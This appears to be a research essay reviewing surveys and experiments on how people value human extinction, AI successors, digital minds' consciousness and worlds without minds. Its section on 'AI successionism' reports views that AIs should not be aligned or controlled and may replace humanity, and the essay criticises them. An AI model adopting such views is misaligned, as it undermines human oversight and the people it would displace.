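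There seems to be no published correction or independent replication, so the best evidence that the findings are robust comes from the original researchers. They found the main pattern in their British, American and Oxford samples, and they report support from five supplementary studies. In his talk, Schubert recalled that someone else had run more informal studies in which people read a fuller case for caring about the long-term future, including ethical arguments, and that this seemed to have a fairly strong effect. Those studies can't replace a replication because they were informal and used a different text.

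### Does reflection lead people to find extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert and colleagues argue that the control group's answers may not reflect people's considered views. They suggest that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later, and that more careful reflection might lead more of them to find extinction uniquely bad. Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, described the study to a wider audience and mentioned cognitive biases that more careful reflection might help people overcome.

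The experiments don't test this claim directly. The researchers changed what participants read, rather than asking some of them to take longer, give reasons or discuss the matter with someone who disagreed. The reminder made people more likely to consider the future, but reflection normally involves weighing several considerations, and nobody received a reminder about the victims. When an audience member asked Schubert about a version that would draw more attention to suffering, he said the team had not considered one. Without such a version, we can't tell whether thinking harder makes people give more weight to the future or whether they give more weight to whatever the researcher has just mentioned.

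Participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Someone asked to remember to consider the long-term consequences may well conclude that a good answer depends on them. But this can't fully explain the results, because the zebra and sterilization versions contained no such hint and the answers still moved in the predicted direction, although not significantly in the American sterilization group. People do seem to respond to the amount of immediate harm, but hinting could have inflated the effect of the reminder.

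The direct evidence on reflectiveness is correlational. In both general-public samples, participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test is a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

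The strength of this link is uncertain because Schubert and colleagues printed inconsistent figures for the British sample. They give an "Exp(B)" of 0.15 and an odds ratio of 1.6, but these are two names for the same quantity. The 0.15 is probably the regression coefficient, which would correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.16. The American figures fit this reading, since a coefficient of 0.21 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.23 and the printed one is 1.2. If the ratio is for one additional correct answer, solving one more puzzle would go with a modest rise in a person's chance of finding extinction uniquely bad, for example from 23% to about 26%.

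High scorers may also differ from other people in ways that have little to do with reflection. They may be better at arithmetic, more patient with hypothetical questions, or more likely to have met the argument before. Oxford selects its students for academic ability, yet 41 of the 65 Oxford students who answered the control question chose the first step. Academic ability evidently doesn't lead most people to Parfit's answer without further prompting.

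People who have thought about the subject for a long time tend to see extinction as uniquely bad. In Study 3, Schubert and colleagues recruited through groups devoted to reducing existential risk and through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They kept only the 71 participants who named existential risk as their most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 24 of 28 in the control group and 35 of 37 in the utopia group found extinction uniquely bad. The difference between the groups was not significant, so these participants apparently didn't need to be told that the future would be a utopia to reach that judgment.

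This is good evidence that the question measures something connected with people's commitments, but poor evidence about the effect of reflection, because people who already found extinction uniquely bad would be the most likely to join such groups. Members also read and discuss this argument, and some may have recognized the example and known the expected answer. The researchers suggest that the judgment may motivate people to work on preventing extinction, but it is just as possible that people join for other reasons and learn the judgment from those around them.

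In a related study, *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked lay people to compare populations that differed in size and happiness. Participants cared about both total and average welfare. Some even thought it better to add new suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. Participants' preference for the population with greater total welfare became stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

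This gives some support to the idea that reflection would change answers about extinction, since a long and happy future adds a huge amount to total welfare. But comparing two populations doesn't require weighing billions of present deaths against future lives, and reflection might have a different effect on questions that do. *The psychology of population ethics*, the researchers' discussion of that study, describes most people's reactions to such questions as very uninformed, often inconsistent and dependent on framing. It adds that people tend to revise their opinions after reasoning more carefully.

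Summarizing his and his colleagues' study for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Schubert similarly wrote that the judgment about extinction "wasn't particularly stable", perhaps because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought about them much. If so, the 23% in the control group and the 50% after the reminder may both reflect first impressions of slightly different descriptions, and there is no particular reason to treat either figure as the public's real view.

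Pessimism about the future could be another reason why people choose the first step. Schubert told his audience that participants in a preliminary study had expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. He considered this good news because he thought factual beliefs were easier to correct than deep moral convictions. In the survey he and his colleagues later published, however, participants on average expected the future to be slightly better than the present. Many of them could still have been pessimistic, but the average doesn't suggest that most of the public is.

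### Changing the numbers without changing the priorities

Even if people could be persuaded that extinction is uniquely bad, they might not want society to do more to prevent it. In two experiments, Coleman and colleagues tried to change how participants think about the stakes, then measured how much priority participants gave to prevention.

In January 2023, researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk became the very highest priority of governments and society. One group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everybody in a city of one million. The researchers hoped the contrast would make the scale of extinction easier to appreciate. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as such a city. If someone cared in proportion to deaths and would make protecting the city the highest priority at a probability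 of 10%, they should do the same for preventing extinction at 0.00125%, even before counting the lost future.

The contrast roughly halved the median answer, from 20% to 9.5%. It also reduced the share of people who required a probability above their own estimate of the extinction risk, from 75.1% to 62.7%. Participants then weighed reducing extinction risk against each of five other issues, including healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other issue) to +3 (strongly favouring work on extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

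Coleman and colleagues infer that people don't set their priorities mainly by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would have to be to take priority. The experiment is a weaker test of this than it may seem. The city question moved about another 12% of the sample to the point where, by their own figures, extinction was likely enough to take priority. If each of those people had moved up one point on the scale, the average would have risen by only 0.12. It actually rose by 0.10, so the data fit an effect of about that size as well as they fit no effect.

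Participants might also have given the lower probabilities mostly to be consistent. A participant who has just written 10% for a city can see that the figure for the whole world should be smaller, so she writes 5%. She could do this without coming to care more about extinction, in which case she would have no reason to change her priorities.

The second experiment, in March 2023, involved 568 Americans. Coleman and colleagues gave one group 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value reasoning, in which you multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. In one exercise, they learned that an unlikely volcanic eruption could be worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Of this group, 85.4% answered at least two of three practice questions correctly. The researchers then told the group to apply the method to extinction.

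The training had almost no effect on the probability at which people would put extinction first. The median was 22% without it and 20% with it. The priority ratings were also nearly identical, at −0.68 and −0.69. But the median estimate of the probability of extinction this century fell from 12% to 5%. As a result, the share of people who estimated a lower probability than they required to put extinction first rose from 60.9% to 77.0%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

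People who thought extinction less likely, and no worse than before, didn't give it a lower priority, although the method they had just learned implied that they should. Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may have failed to transfer the method from volcanoes to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. The researchers also think it plausible that people's priorities are relatively fixed and don't depend much on such calculations.

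The control groups give some reason to doubt that last explanation. Their average rating was 0.54 in January and −0.68 in March, on the same scale and with American participants from the same recruitment platform. The first group leaned slightly towards preventing extinction and the second towards the other issues. This gap is far larger than either intervention's effect and much too large to be chance. In January, participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it occurred, whereas in March they had begun by estimating how likely extinction was. If differences of this kind explain the gap, priorities are quite easy to move, though not by the interventions tested.

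These experiments don't contradict the earlier ones, because neither intervention drew attention to the future. The city question emphasizes the number of deaths, which makes the first of Parfit's two steps look worse, and the training was about how to combine probabilities with stakes. Coleman and colleagues did not test whether people who have just read about a long and happy future would give extinction a higher priority over healthcare and education. Schubert and colleagues described such a future, but they asked participants which step was worse and did not report how those participants would set society's priorities.

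## Would people accept a future in which artificial minds take the place of humans?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people would accept this future. A direct test would ask people to compare extinction that leaves nobody behind with a future in which conscious artificial minds succeed us, or to compare a human future with an equally happy digital one. Existing surveys mostly ask related questions, such as whether anyone should build conscious AI and how we should treat it. Commentators often assume that most people would find replacement repugnant, and they may be right.

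The surveys about extinction don't answer the question either, because the word covers several outcomes. An article in Salon (2023) distinguishes three. Terminal extinction means that our species dies out, whether or not it has successors. Final extinction means that it dies out and has none, which is the only outcome that Torres's questionnaire for philosophers called "terminal extinction". In normative extinction there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity, and consciousness is an obvious candidate. If happy digital minds outlived the last human, our species would be terminally but not finally extinct, and people could disagree about whether the new minds lacked anything important.

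Asking people simply to choose between futures would not be enough to measure what they think of artificial minds replacing humans. Suppose Anna and Ben each rate three futures from 0 to 100.

| Future | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Happy humans | 90 | 90 |
| Equally happy digital minds and no humans | 80 | 10 |
| No minds at all | 0 | 0 |

Anna thinks the digital future would keep most of what makes the human one good, and Ben thinks it would lose most of it. Both would choose the human future over the digital one and the digital one over nothing, so their disagreement shows only in the distances between their ratings. The description would also have to explain how the humans disappeared, because otherwise anyone who pictures a violent takeover by machines will be judging the killing as well as the world that follows it.

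### Support for banning sentient AI

The longest relevant data series comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, which researches attitudes to animals and digital minds, has run it since 2021 with nationally representative samples of American adults. One question is whether respondents support a ban on developing sentient AI.

Support was 58% in 2021. There are two figures for 2023, 69% and 62%, probably because the institute collected data twice that year. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the 62% with the 58% from 2021 and adds a figure of 66% from late 2024. On those figures, support rose steadily by eight percentage points in three years. If the 69% figure is used for 2023 instead, support appears to have jumped and then fallen slightly.

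All these percentages leave out people who answered "no opinion" and count "somewhat agree" as support, so 66% does not mean that two thirds of all American adults firmly want a ban.

Support for the ban also varied with the choice of participants. In the same months of 2024, the researchers put the questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform that many psychologists use, and only 57% supported the ban. The Prolific participants were more liberal, more educated and less religious than the main sample, and 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. Because they saw less danger in AI but also showed less moral concern for it, we can't tell from the comparison whether fear of AI or sympathy for it makes people want a ban. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute ran another wave in 2025, but gives no results from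 it.

Another survey from 2024 found much less support for a ban. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues questioned 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. Among the public, 31% agreed with a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. But 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31% disagreed. Apparently some people want developers to hold back but don't want the government to force them.

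Even among those who took a side, 43% favoured the government ban, far below the 66% the AIMS survey found a few months later. Part of the gap may come from definitions. Dreksler and colleagues asked about subjective experience of any kind, whereas the AIMS survey asked about sentience. A ban on sentient AI may sound more urgent because such machines could suffer. Dreksler and colleagues also offered milder measures. They showed each participant seven of fourteen statements, chosen at random, and 66% of the public agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately. People who can ask for regulation may feel less need to endorse a ban to register their concern.

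### Wanting a ban and valuing the minds

People can want to prevent the creation of minds whose lives they would value if those minds existed. For example, many people would ban human cloning but don't think a cloned child's life would be worthless.

Many Americans must hold both of these attitudes towards AI. In the 2023 AIMS data, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 38% supported giving them legal rights. Even using the lower figure of 62% support for the ban, at least roughly a third of those with an opinion must both want the ban and think that sentient AIs deserve respect. Respecting sentient AIs is far from accepting them in place of humans, but people don't usually think they owe respect to something whose existence has no value.

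Fear is probably one reason people want to ban sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and only 14% disagreed. The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* of 2021 found that 69% thought AI might harm future generations. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, whether or not it is sentient. Support for banning sentient AI was close to this level, so much of the opposition may be to powerful machines in general. Fear of what AIs would do to humans doesn't show how people would judge a world in which digital minds live happily after humans have died out peacefully.

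Others may want to spare the AIs from mistreatment. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analysed forecasts from 2,401 Americans about a world in which sentient AI is common. Participants had mixed expectations about whether people would exploit the AIs' labour, treat them cruelly and use them as research subjects. Someone who expects the worst might support a ban on creating such minds even if she thinks they would matter a great deal, because she doesn't want them to live in servitude.

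The AIMS result that bears most directly on replacement may be from 2021, when 80% of respondents agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. These people would presumably object to handing the world over to AIs while humans are still here. But their answers are about who should be in charge when both exist, so someone who agreed could still think that, after humans had died out, a world of flourishing AIs would be better than an empty one.

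People who oppose a ban do not necessarily accept replacement either. Among the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, 66% disagreed with government bans and 59% disagreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience. They could have given these answers because they expect conscious AI to be useful, value scientific freedom, or think a ban would be impossible to enforce.

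### Would people believe that the minds are conscious?

Researchers could try to exclude fear and exploitation by describing a peaceful world of happy digital minds. But many participants would probably not accept the description.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which 3,455 people imagined future AI systems, some of which behaved, looked and functioned exactly like humans. On average, participants thought that even the most advanced systems had about as much consciousness as an ant, and far less than a chimpanzee. Many gave very low ratings, but others gave very high ones. The 2024 AIMS survey found similar uncertainty about whether sentient AI is possible. In its nationally representative sample, 35% thought it was, 25% thought it wasn't and 40% were not sure.

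Survey participants may not fully believe that artificial minds have feelings, even when told so outright. In an online experiment, researchers told about 400 Americans that computer simulations of human beings would have exactly the same capacity for suffering as biological humans. Participants rated that capacity at only 54 on average, on a scale where 100 meant the capacity of a typical human. They had therefore discounted nearly half of the stated capacity before making any moral judgment.

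This is a serious difficulty for a test of replacement. Ben's rating of 10 for the digital future might mean that he gives little value to happy minds unless they are human, or that he thinks the machines would only imitate happiness. In the second case, he and Anna have rated different futures. Researchers would have to ask participants how conscious they believed the minds to be, and then look at the ratings of those who accepted that the minds were conscious.

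Participants in the experiments gave an AI higher ratings for consciousness when they formed an emotional connection with it, when experts said it was conscious, when it had a body and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Ratings rose most when the AI had developed gradually out of a human and kept that person's memories and other psychological traits.

This last case resembles mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. If everyone uploaded, there might be no biological humans left, but many would say that nobody had been replaced. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* distinguishes uploading from creating a separate successor species in its discussion of the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel hesitated when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the human race should endure, and later mentioned uploading as a way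 for us to become digital beings ourselves.

People who doubt that machines can be conscious may have fewer doubts about uploads, which would remove one objection to a digital future. But a woman might believe that a digital copy of her brain was fully conscious and still think that she had died when the machine replaced her. She could regard a world of uploads as full of valuable lives and also believe that every existing person had been killed. To interpret her attitude to uploading, a survey would have to ask whether she thinks the upload is conscious, whether she thinks it is the same person, and how good she thinks a world of uploads would be.

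### Choosing among twelve futures

In one large survey, people chose between whole futures, including some without humans. The physicist Max Tegmark invited readers of *Life 3.0* (2017), his book about the long-term effects of AI, and other visitors to a website to take part. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) covers the first 14,866 participants. The survey was hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which works on large-scale risks from technology.

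Participants said whether they wanted AI far beyond human level, who should control it, what a future civilization should strive for, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. They also chose among twelve scenarios from the book. In one, called "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give us a graceful exit, and we come to regard them as worthy offspring. In "Conquerors", AIs get rid of us. In "Self-destruction", humanity dies out before creating superintelligence.

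Comparing "Descendants" with "Self-destruction" would come close to the missing test, because humans disappear in both but only "Descendants" has successors. However, respondents picked only a favourite out of twelve scenarios, so if someone chose one with happy humans, we can't tell whether they ranked "Descendants" a close second. The scenarios also differ in many other ways, including how humans disappear. And since anyone interested could take part, the shares for each scenario describe the people drawn to a book and website about AI. We would therefore learn little about what the public thinks of replacement, even from an exact count of the votes.

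### The dispute over AI successors

A small number of people argue openly that AI should succeed us, a position commonly called *AI successionism*. According to the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, supporters believe that AIs could become our moral superiors. They conclude that it would be wrong to suppress such machines, or even to align them with human values, and that we should hand over the world to them even if we go extinct.

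The best-known supporters of such a future have given different reasons. In 2015 Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life. As Tegmark remembered it in an account reported by Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor" and denies that moral value will always reside in humans. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA".

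Page's appeal to evolution is weak, since a development can be natural and still be terrible. Sutton's comparison gives us a reason not to control every choice that an AI makes, but parents who want their children to be free don't usually think the children may kill them. Faggella's point about thumbs suggests a better argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The value of a life depends on the experiences and other mental features in it, and not on whether the mind runs on cells or on chips.
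2. Artificial minds could have these features to at least the same degree as humans.
3. A world of such minds could therefore be at least as good as a human world.
4. We should bring about the better world, even if humans have no place in it.

Anna accepts most of the first three steps. The fourth does not follow from them, because it requires us to bring about the best outcome however much this harms people who already exist. Many moral theories reject that requirement, and so does anyone who thinks a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others.

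In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds that might have stronger claims to resources and influence than humans do, because mass production could give them vast collective benefits. Suppose the resources that support one person could support a thousand equally happy digital minds. If we simply add up welfare, keeping each human means 999 fewer happy lives. But this argument depends on resources being scarce. A rich civilization that spread through space could keep every human comfortable with a negligible fraction of its wealth, so even someone who counted all minds equally would have little reason to want humans gone.

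Defenders of humanity often appeal to partiality. A father may save his own daughter before a stranger's without believing that the stranger's daughter matters less, and we might favour human survival in the same way. Critics reply that the father's reason is his relationship with his daughter, and that merely sharing a species is more like sharing a race, which doesn't justify favouritism. Defenders can answer that humans also share a history, institutions and unfinished projects. But this justifies favouring humans only to the extent that AIs stay outside those projects, and AIs that had grown up among us and contributed to them might have a claim to be included.

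Some psychological evidence suggests that people are partial to their own species in more than one way. *Humans first*, a series of experiments about humans and other animals, found that many participants thought every individual should give priority to its own species, so that a chimpanzee would be entitled to put chimpanzees first. It also found that some participants tended to regard humans as more valuable in an absolute sense.

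If people think about AIs in the same way, these attitudes would lead them to judge replacement differently. Someone who thinks every species should favour its own could agree with Anna that the digital future contains almost as much value, but resist it as firmly as Ben does. She might also accept that the AIs would be entitled to prefer it. Someone who considers humans superior would resist the digital future and also give it a low rating. Asking people which future they would choose therefore can't distinguish the two attitudes, and the experiments with animals can't show how common each would be towards digital minds.

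People can also oppose replacement out of caution, even if they aren't partial to humans. If we don't fully understand what makes human lives valuable, we can't check whether our successors have it, and we couldn't undo a mistake once humans were gone. This objection challenges only step 2 of the argument. It would weaken as we learned more about AI consciousness, so it doesn't require us to prefer humans forever.

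Futurism objects that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that humans and other conscious, intelligent beings have an important role in the universe. These views don't contradict each other, because one can believe that consciousness and intelligence matter enormously and that humans matter only because they are conscious and intelligent. But a successionist who believes this must show that the machines would be conscious and intelligent too, and a remark about DNA doesn't show that.

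### What experts expect of digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds will be positive or negative overall. If suffering outweighs happiness in digital minds, even someone who values digital and human happiness equally would have good reason to oppose a digital future.

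The experts considered digital minds quite likely. Their median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 65% that someone will create them by 2100 and 20% that they will exist by 2030. According to PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a recorded discussion of the survey, participants considered only minds with at least as much capacity for welfare as a typical human. The forecasts are therefore stronger claims than they may look, because they exclude systems with very little experience. But according to the survey's summary, people who consider digital minds likely or important may have been more willing to take part.

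These forecasts don't measure what the experts would welcome. An expert who gave digital minds a 65% chance might look forward to them or be campaigning to stop them.

### Do AI developers accept replacement?

No survey seems to support the claim, sometimes made online, that 5 to 10% of people in AI development would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The claim that developers commonly hold such views rests mostly on interviews, public statements and journalists' impressions.

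According to the Vox article, successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Its evidence is that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a gathering on the subject. This shows that the idea has an audience inside major AI companies, but people can attend a talk without agreeing with the speaker, and an event devoted to an idea tends to attract those who like it.

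*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard symposium how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Before the event, their median answer was in the range from 40 to 60%. The median among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Self-selection probably explains only part of the gap, because the wording and dates also differed, but the attendees' answers are still a poor guide to the opinions of AI developers.

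The 5% from the 2023 survey is a typical researcher's estimate of how *likely* the outcome is, not the share of researchers who would accept it. Someone who would welcome AI successors and someone who dreads them could both answer 5%. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues doesn't measure acceptance either. In that survey, 59% of AI researchers disagreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, but they were not asked whether such systems should ever replace humans.

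An anonymous survey of a random sample of AI developers could provide a real figure. Anonymity would matter, since the organizers of the gathering admitted the Vox reporter only on the condition that no one except the keynote speakers be quoted by name. The question would also have to be specific, because being content for humanity to fade out over centuries and be succeeded by happy digital descendants is a different view from accepting being killed by a machine next year.

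## Do people see value in a world without consciousness?

Large majorities say that nature deserves protection for its own sake, and people are more willing to protect a machine if it has experiences than if it has none. We can't infer from either opinion whether they would see any value in a world where nothing ever felt anything. To test that, we have to imagine a world that contains something attractive but no mind to appreciate it. Philosophers still discuss two thought experiments that come close to this, by G. E. Moore and Richard Routley.

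### The beautiful world that nobody sees

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore replies to Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore asks us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, "one heap of filth". No human being will ever see either world. Moore holds that the beautiful one would still be better, and that we should produce it rather than the other if we could.

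If Moore is right, one world can be better than another without being better for anybody. Sidgwick's defenders have a good reply. To compare the two worlds, we have to picture them, and as we do, we enjoy one and recoil from the other. Our preference may come from those reactions, even though the description says that nobody ever sees either world.

The comparison also does not show that someone who chooses the beautiful world sees value in it. A person who values the heap of filth at −5 and the unseen beautiful world at 0 would still choose the beautiful world. To find out whether she thinks it is worth anything, we would have to ask her to compare it with empty space. We would also have to specify that the worlds contain no animals, because Moore mentions only human observers.

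Later in the same book, Moore conceded that the mere existence of beauty has negligible value compared with the consciousness of it. In *Ethics* (1912), he was inclined to think that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

### The last man

In a 1973 paper on whether we need a new, environmental ethic, Routley imagined the last survivor of a worldwide collapse, who destroys every living thing he can, animal or plant. We can suppose that he does it painlessly, and no other person is left to suffer from the loss.

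Routley was criticizing a principle he saw as central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish as long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. If "others" means other people, the principle implies that the last man does nothing wrong. Routley expected his readers to disagree, and he concluded that the principle leaves something out.

Critics can condemn the last man without seeing any value in mindless things. He kills animals, and even a painless death deprives an animal of any pleasures it would have had. The philosopher Robin Attfield avoided this complication by having the last man cut down the last elm instead. But we might still be judging the man rather than the loss of the tree. Thomas Hill suggested in 1983 that when someone destroys part of the natural world, we can ask what sort of person would do that. Someone who fells a healthy tree for no reason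 seems callous or arrogant, whether or not the tree has any value of its own.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving one group the story of the man and the elm, and another group a story in which lightning destroys the same tree after the man has died. People who value the tree should regret its loss in either story, while people who object only to the man's conduct should be indifferent to the lightning. Even people who would regret both losses might not see value in creating a forest on a dead planet, since many people mind losing something more than never having had it.

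### Nature for its own sake

Public opinion about nature seems at first to support Moore and Routley. In *Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom*, Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson (2015) argue that conservation should rest on nature's intrinsic value, meaning its value beyond its usefulness. They say sociological and cultural evidence indicates that belief in this value is widespread. The 1992 United Nations convention on biodiversity also starts from nature's intrinsic value, and Ecuador, Bolivia and Switzerland assert it in legal or constitutional provisions.

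In *Does Nature Have Value Beyond What it Provides Humans?*, written for general readers, Nelson, Bruskotter and Vucetich conclude that we are more morally mature than we might have imagined, because many people agree that nature matters for its own sake. But if agreeing sounds mature and disagreeing sounds selfish, some people will agree without having thought much about it.

In a 2024 survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the American public whether society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake". They defined welfare as rights, interests or well-being. The table shows the percentages who somewhat or strongly agreed.

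| Group | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Business corporations and organizations | 49% | 47% |
| AI systems with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI systems without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

The environment, which the researchers illustrated with "rivers, trees, nature itself", did as well as animals and about twice as well as AI systems with subjective experience. If people thought only conscious things could matter for their own sake, they should have put the AI systems ahead of the environment.

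However, about half of each group also agreed that society should protect corporations for their own sake. Corporations have no experiences apart from those of the people in them, and few philosophers would say that they matter in themselves. Many participants probably took "for their own sake" to mean only that the thing deserves protection. Some of the 91% who agreed about the environment may have been thinking of clean water and a stable climate.

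Even a sincere belief in nature's intrinsic value doesn't commit anyone to valuing a mindless world, because nature is full of sentient animals. Vucetich and colleagues distinguish several views about what has intrinsic value:

- Anthropocentrism: only humans have it.
- Zoocentrism: animals have it too.
- Biocentrism: all living organisms have it.
- Ecocentrism: species, ecosystems and other collectives have it as well.

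Zoocentrists and ecocentrists can both say that nature matters for its own sake, but a zoocentrist may see no value in a planet with only moss and trees. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by asking about a planet with animals, one with only plants and one of bare rock.

The disagreement is partly about which trait gives a thing intrinsic value. Vucetich and colleagues propose asking which trait gives humans intrinsic value, then looking for it elsewhere. If that trait is the capacity to feel pain, mammals and birds qualify but plants don't. If it is conation, an unconscious striving to grow and reproduce, every organism qualifies. Some ecologists and philosophers have credited ecosystems with intrinsic value because they are resilient and interconnected, although other ecologists doubt that ecosystems have these properties.

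The argument from conation, which values plants for their striving, might also imply that Bostrom's uninhabited society has value. Unconscious machines that repaired themselves, built copies and spread to other planets would be striving in much the same sense as a plant. Anyone who accepts the argument for plants would have to explain why it doesn't apply to the machines. They might answer that a plant's striving is its own, while the machines only continue what their designers started.

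Valuing nature for its own sake also differs from valuing a world without minds. Vucetich and colleagues give the example of a hammer inherited from grandparents. Its owner has good reason to care for it for what it is, beyond its use for driving nails, though other people don't share that obligation. The hammer's special value depends on a person with a family history. Some people may similarly value a forest as more than a means to something else, yet think its value would disappear if nobody were left to care about it. Vucetich and colleagues would disagree, because they think the reasons for valuing nature hold for everyone, whatever their personal history.

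### A river and a robot puppy

A second survey allows a closer comparison between nature and machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate AI systems, animals, objects and other things from 0 to 100. Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities, with a picture and a short description. The ratings covered agency (planning and self-control), experience (feeling pleasure and pain) and moral patiency (the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly). The researchers measured moral patiency by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

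Participants rated the river very low on agency and experience but high on moral patiency. They rated Jennie, a robot puppy made to comfort people, slightly higher than the river on experience. Jennie's average moral patiency score was 35.9, the highest of any AI system but far below the river's. Ladak and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people placed robots and AI further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees.

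So people's moral concern for a thing doesn't depend only on how much mind they perceive in it. They may also care about whether it is alive, natural, beautiful or useful. Another possible explanation for the river's high rating is that participants had just read that rivers provide fresh water and support ecosystems. "Harming" a river suggests pollution, which hurts the fish in it and the people who drink from it. To test whether people value a river apart from its effects on any minds, the researchers would have had to describe one on a lifeless planet.

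Even if people value a lifeless river, they might not value an unconscious civilization. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 53% of public respondents disagreed that society should protect AI systems without subjective experience for their own sake, which suggests that many people wouldn't value such a civilization. Someone could agree with both Routley and Bostrom by valuing an unconscious planet of forests but not an unconscious planet of factories.

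### How much experience matters among machines

Comparing AI systems with each other isolates the effect of experience better than comparing a river with a robot, which differ in many other ways. Among the 14 systems that Ladak and colleagues included, a system's moral patiency rose by 0.43 points for each extra point of perceived experience and by 0.20 points for each extra point of perceived agency. People who thought a machine could feel were more concerned about it, and its perceived ability to feel counted for about twice as much as its perceived ability to plan.

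The same statistical model predicts a moral patiency of about 17 out of 100 for an AI system with no perceived agency or experience. This may not reflect concern for mindless machines, since participants gave a rock an average of 11.7. People tend to avoid the bottom of a scale, and a few careless answers can lift an average above zero. Researchers who ask about a mindless world will need a similar baseline, such as a planet of bare gravel, before they can treat a low rating above zero as evidence that people see value in such a world.

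These results are correlational. People who feel sorry for a machine may credit it with more feeling because they already care about it. A conjoint experiment can address this by showing people made-up profiles whose features vary independently, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. Ladak, Harris and Anthis ran one in 2024 with eleven features of AI systems. They found that whether the AI expressed emotions was one of the strongest influences on how much moral consideration people gave it.

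However, a machine could cry without feeling anything, and people might be moved by the crying even if they knew this. Dreksler and colleagues avoided this problem by stating whether the AI systems had subjective experience. As the table shows, describing them as having it raised the share who wanted to protect them for their own sake from 22% to 43% among the public and from 12% to 46% among AI researchers. Subjective experience therefore matters to many people, but most of the public still did not agree that society should protect AI systems that had it.

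### Which capacities make a being matter?

In the same survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked how much each of eight capacities contributes to an entity deserving moral consideration. They explained that such an entity matters for its own sake and that we have a responsibility to consider it when our decisions affect it. The scale ran from "not at all" to "a great deal", and the table gives the percentages at each end for 767 members of the public and 525 AI researchers.

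| Capacity | Public: a great deal | Public: not at all | Researchers: a great deal | Researchers: not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 44% | 11% | 41% | 6% |
| Self-awareness | 42% | 8% | 41% | 7% |
| Feeling good or bad | 39% | 10% | 41% | 5% |
| Free will | 39% | 11% | 38% | 12% |
| Perception and awareness | 33% | 8% | 19% | 22% |
| Subjective experience | 33% | 8% | 30% | 6% |
| Motivation and action | 28% | 11% | 22% | 16% |
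| Intelligence | 25% | 14% | 14% | 31% |

The public and the researchers both put emotions and self-awareness near the top and intelligence at the bottom, but the public's averages varied much less. On a scale from 0 to 4, they ranged from 2.35 for intelligence to 2.87 for self-awareness, while the researchers' ranged from 1.58 for intelligence to 2.96 for emotions.

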